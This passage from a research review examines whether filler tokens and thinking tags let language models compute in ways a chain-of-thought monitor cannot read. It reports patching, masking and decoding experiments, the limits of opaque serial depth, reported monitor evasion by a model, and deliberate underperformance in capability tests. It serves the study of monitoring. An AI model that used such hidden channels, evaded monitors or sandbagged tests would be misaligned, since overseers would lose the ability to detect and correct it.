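| Kimi K2.5 | 23.4% → 22.8% | 92.0% → 95.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.0% → 9.7% | 69.6% → 69.2% |

The largest gain in the study, from 61.7 to 91.7 percent for Claude Opus 4.6 on arithmetic, probably overstates the effect of filler tokens. About 90 percent of outputs in that condition contained explicit reasoning despite the instruction not to include it. Baherwani and colleagues discarded those outputs, and the remaining problems may have been easier. For Opus 4.5, they could prefill the word "Answer:", which almost eliminated the explicit reasoning.

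Filler after the question raised Opus 4.5's multiplication accuracy by 8.9 points, and filler before it raised accuracy by 1.6, which agrees with the result for DeepSeek V3. In Qwen3-235B, the effect also depended on the number of solved examples. Random numbers and digits of pi reduced multiplication accuracy with no examples and raised it with ten.

In some cases the filler evidently acted as a signal. Qwen3.5-397B solved 90.6 percent of the multiplications without filler and almost none after a list of animals. The list made it abandon the short-answer format and write long responses.

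Filler also helped Opus 4.5 follow an instruction that depended on an answer it had not yet written. The system prompt told it to output "N/A" whenever the correct product was odd. It did so in 33.5 percent of those cases without filler and 44.5 percent with it, while its accuracy on the other multiplications held up. Filler gave no significant gain on two harder conditions. A product is odd exactly when both factors are odd, so the model could check the easy condition without multiplying, and filler may only have helped it notice the factors' last digits. With filler, Qwen3-235B went from 0 to 98.8 percent on the same condition, but its accuracy on the remaining multiplications fell from 69.4 to 52.1 percent.

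Training didn't reliably make filler useful. After reinforcement learning on multiplication, Qwen3-235B solved 73.2 percent of 10,000 problems without filler and 73.6 percent with it, a difference within the noise. Cai and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on reasoning in which filler replaced part of the text, and the standard version gained nothing from filler. A modified version, which carries an additional state from each token to the early layers of the next, improved from 21 to 40 percent on GSM8K after a thousand filler tokens, and the gain disappeared when they zeroed the carried state. This fits the limit on serial steps, which the modification removes, but the experiment doesn't test the key-value cache.

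### Patching between two kinds of filler

Baherwani and colleagues ran their internal tests on Qwen3-235B. For patching, they used a task in which the model counts the variables in a piece of code. Here 100 tokens of animal names helped a lot and 100 tokens of Fibonacci numbers helped little. They copied the residual stream at all filler positions from an animal run into a Fibonacci run, one layer at a time, and computed how much of the difference in accuracy $a$ this recovered:

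$$\text{recovery} = \frac{a_{\text{patched}} - a_{\text{Fibonacci}}}{a_{\text{animals}} - a_{\text{Fibonacci}}}$$

| Layer patched | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|
| 0 | 95% |
| 10 | 93% |
| 20 | 111% |
| 30 | 114% |
| 40 | 79% |
| 50 | 54% |
| 60 | 40% |
| 70 | −13% |
| 80 | −7% |
| 90 | −6% |

Patching any tested layer from 0 to 30 recovered over 90 percent of the gap, but patching a single position recovered no meaningful part of it. The paper concludes that the benefit originates in the early layers and is spread over the whole sequence.

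The results don't fully support the conclusion about early layers. At layer 0, a filler token's state contains little beyond which word it is. Patching all of the filler there is almost the same as replacing the Fibonacci numbers with animal names and running the model normally, so it should recover most of the gap whatever the filler does. The study's probe results support this reading. A probe trained to predict the correct count from the animal tokens scored 20 percent at layer 0, which is chance, and 70 percent at layer 75. The layer 0 patch therefore worked even though the probe detected nothing about the answer in the copied states.

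The decline in the later layers is more informative. A patch at one layer changes only what later tokens can read at higher layers. Recovery was complete at layer 30 and gone by layer 70, which suggests that later tokens read the relevant information from the filler mainly between those layers. The paper gives no error bars for the ratios, so the exact boundaries are uncertain.

The test also can't identify what the later tokens take from the filler. The two runs use the same problem with different filler words, so the animal tokens might hold a better partial count or a general state that makes the model count more carefully. Baherwani and colleagues note that early states may steer later computation without containing any of it. Patching from an animal run on a different problem would separate these explanations. If the model then gave the other problem's count, the filler would be storing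 a count. If accuracy still improved on the problem in the run being patched, the benefit wouldn't depend on the stored content.

### Filler that can't read the question

The masking tests used multiplication problems. One mask stopped the filler from attending to any earlier text, while the answer could still attend to both the filler and the question. Under this mask, the filler's cache entries depend only on its own words and positions, so they can't contain the numbers to be multiplied or anything computed from them.

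| Setting | No filler | Filler | Masked filler |
|---|---|---|---|
| No examples, counting, first test | 57.3% | 60.9% | 60.7% |
| No examples, counting, second test | 41.8% | 47.2% | 48.8% |
| Ten examples, random numbers | 64.3% | 66.4% | 68.4% |

The gain remained in every row when the filler was masked. In the first test, the log-probability of the correct answer rose by 0.63 with ordinary filler and by 0.64 with masked filler. This is stronger evidence than the accuracies, which each have a standard error of about 1.5 points with 1,000 problems. The paper doesn't explain why accuracy without filler was 57 percent in one test and about 42 percent in the other.

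Differences between the remaining masks are too small to interpret. In the second test, Baherwani and colleagues measured accuracy without masking or examples four times, and the results ranged from 47.2 to 50.8 percent. Stopping the filler tokens from attending to one another lowered accuracy by 2.7 points, which is less than that 3.6-point range. With ten examples, blocking attention from random-number filler to the examples alone lowered accuracy by 1.5 points, but blocking its attention to all earlier text, including the examples, raised accuracy by 2 points. In two other ten-example tests, with pi digits and counting, ordinary filler hadn't improved accuracy, so those results can show only that the mask left the log-probability unchanged.

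Several mechanisms could explain a benefit from filler that contains no information about the problem. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) suggests that pause tokens may act like attention sinks and so keep the information in real tokens from blending together. It also suggests that pause tokens after a text give its last words more room to pass on their information, but that would require the filler to attend to those words, which the mask prevents. Filler also increases the distance between the question and the answer, which changes the attention scores through the positional rotation. It may also signal that a considered answer comes next.

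A mask that stops the answer tokens from attending to the filler would help to choose among these explanations. If the gain remained, that would rule out a sink effect at the answer and make distance more likely. Baherwani and colleagues describe such a mask, but their tables contain no result for it.

### Why the two studies can both be right

The studies seem to disagree about whether filler works by storing information, but they tested different things.

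| | *Reading Between the Dots* | Baherwani and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model edited | DeepSeek V3, 4-bit | Qwen3-235B |
| Tasks | Adding recalled facts, solving equations | Counting variables (patching), multiplication (masking) |
| Size of the filler gain | 18 points on one-fact addition, 30 on equations | About 3 to 9 points on multiplication without examples |
| Difference between donor and recipient | The problem | The filler's words |
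| Main measure | Rank and frequency of the donor's answer | Accuracy, log-probability of the correct answer |
| Result | The answer moves towards the donor's | The gain survives when the filler can't read the question |

Transplants show that content stored in filler can affect the answer, but filler can also raise accuracy when a mask removes that content. Both effects may occur in the same model. DeepSeek V3 could gain part of its 18 points because the dots hold the atomic number and part because they change how attention is spread. Qwen3-235B could store partial products in unmasked filler and still do equally well when the mask removes them. The almost identical log-probabilities suggest that storage probably doesn't contribute much in that setting, although the model may have switched to another method under the mask.

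The tasks may explain part of the difference. Retrieving a fact and then adding to it splits naturally into a value to store and a short final step. Four-digit multiplication has many partial results that depend on one another's carries, and it's less obvious which of them the dots could usefully hold.

Filler before the question gave DeepSeek V3 and Claude Opus 4.5 little or no benefit, which supports the view that filler after the question stores information. But filler before the question also leaves the distance between question and answer unchanged, so this result doesn't rule out an effect of distance. The decisive comparison would apply the mask from the Qwen3 study to DeepSeek V3's one-fact addition. If accuracy fell from 72 percent to near 54, the gain would depend on what the dots take from earlier text. If it stayed near 72, the information found with the transplants would be usable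 but unnecessary for the gain.

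## What the tests imply for monitoring written reasoning

The transplants at filler tokens suggest an argument against relying on a chain-of-thought monitor:

1. The monitor reads only text.
2. A marker's text is the same for every problem.
3. Replacing a marker's cached entries with those from another problem changes the answer.
4. Something that affects the answer therefore passes through a place the monitor doesn't read.

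The conclusion follows, but step 3 has support only for some markers, and step 4 matters less for safety than it may seem to.

### How well each step holds

Step 1 is true of the reasoning, but monitors usually see more than the reasoning. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor as an automated system that reads the reasoning and other relevant information, which could include the question, the answer and the model's actions. Step 2 is true of the marker's wording, but the marker's position can vary with the problem, and the monitor can see that position too.

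Step 3 holds for filler tokens in DeepSeek V3. The MEMENTO result supports it too, but only for a model trained to use such cache entries. The transplant is still missing for thinking tags, and biasing attention to the closing tag didn't test storage. Baherwani and colleagues don't claim that filler would get past a monitor in a realistic case of misbehaviour.

Step 4 is also true of ordinary words. The model caches keys and values for the word "seventeen", and a monitor doesn't read those either. Hidden content is just easiest to prove at markers, because their text can't be its source. It matters for safety only if it includes something the monitor needs and can't find in the text.

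The information cached at a closing tag might not matter for monitoring. If the reasoning ends in "17 + 5 = 22", the tag could hold "22", which the monitor has already read. It could also hold only a signal that the reasoning is over, or something new that rarely changes an answer, as with the filler transplants in DeepSeek V3, which seldom produced the donor's answer outright.

### Same reasoning text, different hidden cause

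An experimenter could separate these possibilities by copying cache entries between two runs that have the same reasoning text but different hidden causes. Suppose one run's prompt includes "A professor thinks the answer is B" and the other's has C instead of B. The experimenter gives both runs the same reasoning, which doesn't mention the professor and stops before choosing an option. The experimenter then copies the closing tag's entries at every layer from the C run into the B run.

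| What the tag's entries hold | Transplant between different problems | Transplant between runs with the same reasoning and different hints |
|---|---|---|
| A result that the reasoning also states | Answer moves towards the donor's | No movement |
| A phase signal | No movement | No movement |
| An influence missing from the reasoning | Depends on the pair | Answer moves towards the donor's hint |

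If the answer moves from B towards C, the tag has influenced it in a way that nobody could have detected by reading the reasoning. To judge whether the effect is large enough to matter, the experimenter could also transplant the cache entries for the whole reasoning. If that raises the share of C answers by 30 percentage points and transplanting the tag's entries alone raises it by 1, the ordinary words are a bigger concern for monitoring than the tag.

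The answer tokens can also attend directly to the hint in the prompt, so the test should run once with the hint visible to them and once with it masked. The supplied reasoning has to be plausible after either hint, or the mismatch itself may affect the model's output. One way to check is to compare the probabilities the model assigns to that reasoning after each hint.

### Hints that neither the reasoning nor the answer mentions

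In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) looked for influences on models' answers that their written text didn't mention. He gave 12 open-weight reasoning models 498 exam questions with misleading hints of six kinds, such as a professor's opinion or a leaked answer key. In 10,506 responses, the model chose the wrong option the hint pointed to. Young then searched the reasoning and the answer separately for words related to the hint.

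| Where hint-related words appeared | Share of responses |
|---|---|
| Reasoning and answer | 32.4% |
| Reasoning only | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

These figures are mostly encouraging for monitors that can read the reasoning, because hint-related words appeared in the reasoning in 88 percent of cases and in the answer in 33 percent.

Young analysed only text and didn't examine or edit the cache, so the remaining 11.8 percent of responses (1,236) don't establish that the hint acted through hidden channels such as markers. The hint stayed in the prompt, so every token of the reasoning and the answer could attend to it. Its influence could have passed through any of those tokens, or straight from the prompt to the answer.

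Some of the 1,236 may not involve hidden influence. The keyword search misses paraphrases, such as a remark that the person asking seems knowledgeable. Young also counts every wrong answer that matches the hint as influenced, even if the model would have given it without the hint. If the models would get 15 percent of the questions wrong without a hint and spread their errors evenly over three wrong options, about 1,750 of the roughly 35,000 responses would match the hint by chance, although the reasoning in many of these might still mention it. The true share could also be higher than 11.8 percent, because words on Young's list such as "source" and "pattern" can appear without referring to the hint.

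The rate also varied with the kind of hint. It was 2.4 percent for a professor's opinion and about 38 percent for a visual pattern, though only 186 responses followed a visual pattern.

The transplant experiment could use texts from Young's data, which include reasoning that apparently never mentions the hint. An experimenter could replay the same text after the original hint and after a hint of equal length that points to another option.

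### How long a chain of reasoning can pass through markers

Even if markers carry hidden content, the number of layers in a standard model limits how many dependent steps of reasoning they can support, as it does for filler. Let $h_{\ell,i}$ be the residual stream at token $i$ after layer $\ell$. Then

$$h_{\ell,i} = F_\ell\big(h_{\ell-1,1},\,\dots,\,h_{\ell-1,i}\big), \qquad \ell = 1,\dots,L$$

where $F_\ell$ stands for everything layer $\ell$ does. Each read through the cache moves information up at least one layer, so a chain of reads may cross a thousand tokens but ends after at most $L$ reads.

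A model can restart the chain of computation from the first layer only by writing an informative token, such as "22". A dot or a closing tag returns to the first layer only the little information that its position reveals.

Suppose a calculation has ten steps, each of which needs the previous step's result and takes 8 layers. The calculation needs 80 layers, so a 60-layer model can't finish it without writing something informative along the way, no matter how many dots it has. With enough dots, the model might run many seven-step calculations in parallel.

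Layers are an uneven unit, because one layer can do much more than another. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, instead count simple operations, such as adding two numbers. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain of such operations between points that a person can interpret, for example two written tokens. For Gemma 3 27B, a Google model, with $T$ tokens of text, they calculate an upper bound of

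$$11{,}322 + 20\log_2 T$$

The logarithm comes from attention, which sums over all the tokens. Adding $T$ numbers in pairs takes about $\log_2 T$ rounds. Doubling the length of the text with only dots would therefore add 20 operations to a chain of more than 11,000, while one informative token lets the model start another chain of that length.

*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rule for which tokens count as interpretable. The rule includes thinking tags because people can understand what a tag means. This applies only to the tag's text. Its cached entries remain opaque, and a chain of computation that runs through them still counts towards the opaque serial depth.

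The limit depends on the architecture. In this table, $D$ is the length of the model's internal vectors and $T_{\text{cot}}$ is the number of reasoning steps. The growth rates in the first three rows come from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, and the one in the last row comes from Sheffield and colleagues.

| Architecture | Growth of opaque serial depth | Effect of an extra marker |
|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | $L(\log T + \log D)$ | Almost none |
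| With recurrent layers, which pass a state from token to token | $(L + T)\log D$ | Can add a serial step |
| Latent reasoning, which feeds the top vector back in instead of a token | $L\,T_{\text{cot}}(\log T + \log D)$ | Little, because the latent steps add the depth |
| Looped transformer, which runs the same layers several times | Depth of one loop × number of loops | Depends on the cache |

In a looped transformer, the effect depends on which cached entries each loop can read. If the first loop at a new token can read what the last loop stored at an earlier token, information returns to the first loop without any informative text, and each marker could lengthen the chain. Some open models already depart from the standard design, including Kimi-K3, which uses a form of linear attention. Sheffield and colleagues find that it has much more depth per layer than standard models, which they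 consider somewhat concerning.

A limit on depth also doesn't measure ability. In *Think Fast*, Gould and Ward (2026) tested frontier models on more than 30,000 questions without written reasoning. GPT-5.5 succeeded half the time on tasks that take a person over 3 minutes, and the task length at which frontier models succeed half the time has doubled roughly every year for six years. Their median forecasts for this length exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and 25 minutes by 2030, with wide uncertainty. Sheffield and colleagues find that the depth of open-weight models has grown slowly over recent years. If this is also true of closed models, most of the gain came from better use of a similar depth, and the architecture won't prevent further gains soon.

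### The case for monitoring that rests on this limit

Korbak and colleagues give two reasons why written reasoning may reveal misbehaviour. Hard enough tasks require a model to write out its reasoning, because long serial reasoning must pass through the text. A model may also tend to write out its reasoning when the task doesn't require it, but they trust this tendency less because training could weaken it.

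Schulz builds a two-part safety case on the necessity of written reasoning. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Developers would first show that the model can't carry out a dangerous task without its written reasoning. They would then show that a monitor would catch any reasoning that makes the task possible.

Hidden computation at markers doesn't defeat this argument, provided the tests without written reasoning allow for it. Testers have to measure the most the model can do without informative text, so they should give it filler, such as dots. If it still fails at the dangerous task, the extra parallel computation that filler allows isn't enough for that task. Hidden computation at the dots during harmless tasks doesn't undermine the argument.

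Such tests can overestimate what a model can do without written reasoning, because the model may reason in its answer. They can also underestimate it, because the model may underperform on purpose, and Schulz knows of no reliable way to detect or prevent this.

The filler test also differs from normal use because its markers follow only a question, while a closing tag in normal use may follow thousands of words of reasoning whose results the model can draw on. A model that fails with dots alone might therefore succeed by taking a hidden final step after useful written work. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that the depth limit guarantees only that some of the reasoning appears in the text. The incriminating part could still be missing. They also leave open whether the most serious harms need long reasoning at all.

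Schulz proposes a training method in which a frozen copy of the model processes the same text, and its keys and values replace those of the model in training. The model in training then has to make its text useful to the frozen copy, which should discourage it from developing a private code. The proposal has a weakness at markers, because models store information at filler tokens without special training, and a frozen copy would do the same. Wu and Shomali's trained readers also learned to extract more from a cache written by an unmodified model, so freezing what a model writes to the cache doesn't stop it from learning to read more there.

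### What OpenAI has said about Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says the model is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its written reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. It sometimes evaded monitoring when evaluators instructed it to. The Stack quotes the model's system card as reporting "a substantial decrease" in monitorability, which was lower at most output lengths.

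In the system card, OpenAI adds that it has seen no evidence of reasoning concealed within ordinary text, and that the risk of evasion may therefore be largely limited to tasks that need less reasoning. The same limit follows from the depth argument. The findings come mostly from adversarial tests, and Astra was less likely than Sol to violate safety restrictions overall. OpenAI still describes preserving monitorability as a core research goal, but also calls for auditing methods that go beyond the chain of thought.

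The cause of the decrease is unclear. According to Fortune (2026), The Information first reported that Astra uses recurrent depth, meaning it runs some layers repeatedly. Sheffield and colleagues quote a reply from Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, that the depth of the computation graph in OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. They think Astra could still be two or three times as deep as the models just before it, which might have contributed to the decrease. The essay *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* argues that looping matters less than total depth, and that a 32-layer model looped twice is no harder to monitor than a 64-layer model run once.

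That comparison holds if each token's early loops can't read what the last loop stored at earlier tokens. If they can, it would matter whether Pachocki means the depth for one token or for a whole response, and he doesn't specify this in the quoted statement. Nothing in these statements connects Astra's lower monitorability to thinking tags or other markers.

Redwood Research, a safety organisation, has asked developers to disclose how their models reason and communicate without text, including whether agents receive parts of one another's key-value cache. Such sharing would amount to routine cache patching, and a monitor would have no text of the transfer to read.

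### Reading the hidden states

A monitor with access to the model's internal states could read more than the text. *Reading Between the Dots* tested this on filler tokens in DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. Its decoding method needs no training and no examples with known answers:

1. Run the model and save the residual stream at every layer and filler position.
2. For layers 30 to 60, get word probabilities from each state with the logit lens. Subtract the average over many examples, which removes tokens that are always likely there.
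3. For each example, add up the remaining scores over all layers and positions, and keep the 50 highest-scoring tokens.
4. Give this list to another language model, the judge, without the question or the answer, and ask what the first model was thinking about.

The researchers counted a success if the hidden value was among the top two guesses of the judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6. For two-fact addition, both addends had to be among the two guesses. The table compares this method with taking the top two relevant tokens from the list.

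| Task | Model | Without a judge | With the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-fact addition | DeepSeek V3 | 84.8% | 94.3% |
| Two-fact addition | DeepSeek V3 | 35.2% | 82.3% |
| Two-fact addition | Kimi K2 | 74.1% | 90.0% |
| Letter of a name | DeepSeek V3 | 66.9% | 92.7% |
| Letter of a name | Kimi K2 | 62.4% | 90.2% |
| Equations | DeepSeek V3 | 82.1% | 82.6% |

These rates cover only problems that the model answered correctly. When it failed at two-fact addition, both addends were often still readable at the filler, but their sum was not. In those cases, an auditor could see that the model had retrieved the facts but failed to add them.

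The judge gets much of its advantage from context. When the researchers removed everything except numbers from the list, the judge's success on two-fact addition in DeepSeek V3 fell from 82.3 to 36.4 percent. When they kept the words but replaced the two addends with random numbers, the judge still named both addends in 39.2 percent of cases. It probably worked them out from words such as the names of elements. The researchers conclude that the judge selects from values in the list, but these addends were no longer there. The element names point to facts in the question, which a monitor can already read. The equations avoid this problem because their variable names are meaningless, and there the judge added almost nothing to an already high rate.

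All the tasks have a hidden value that fits in a word or a number, and nobody had trained the models to conceal it. The researchers expect that a goal or an intention to deceive would be harder to decode. The logit lens can miss information that doesn't correspond to vocabulary, and it doesn't show what attention patterns contribute. The method also needs the model's full internal states, so outsiders can't use it on closed models.

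A closing tag would be harder to decode than filler because the method adds up weak evidence from many positions, and a tag is a single token. Subtracting the average also works best when the examples are similar, as they were here, but a deployed monitor would see a mixture of tasks.

Successful decoding at a tag would need controls before it could count as evidence of hidden reasoning. Fatima, in *When Depth Adds Nothing*, trained a tiny looped model on a task whose input sometimes leaked how to earn the reward. Probes at every loop perfectly distinguished inputs with the leak from inputs without it, but so did probes on the model before that training and probes on the input embeddings alone. Similarly, a probe that detects a professor's hint at the closing tag might show only that the prompt contained the hint. To show that it detects the hint's influence on the answer, the probe would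 have to distinguish responses where the model followed the hint from responses where it ignored the same hint.
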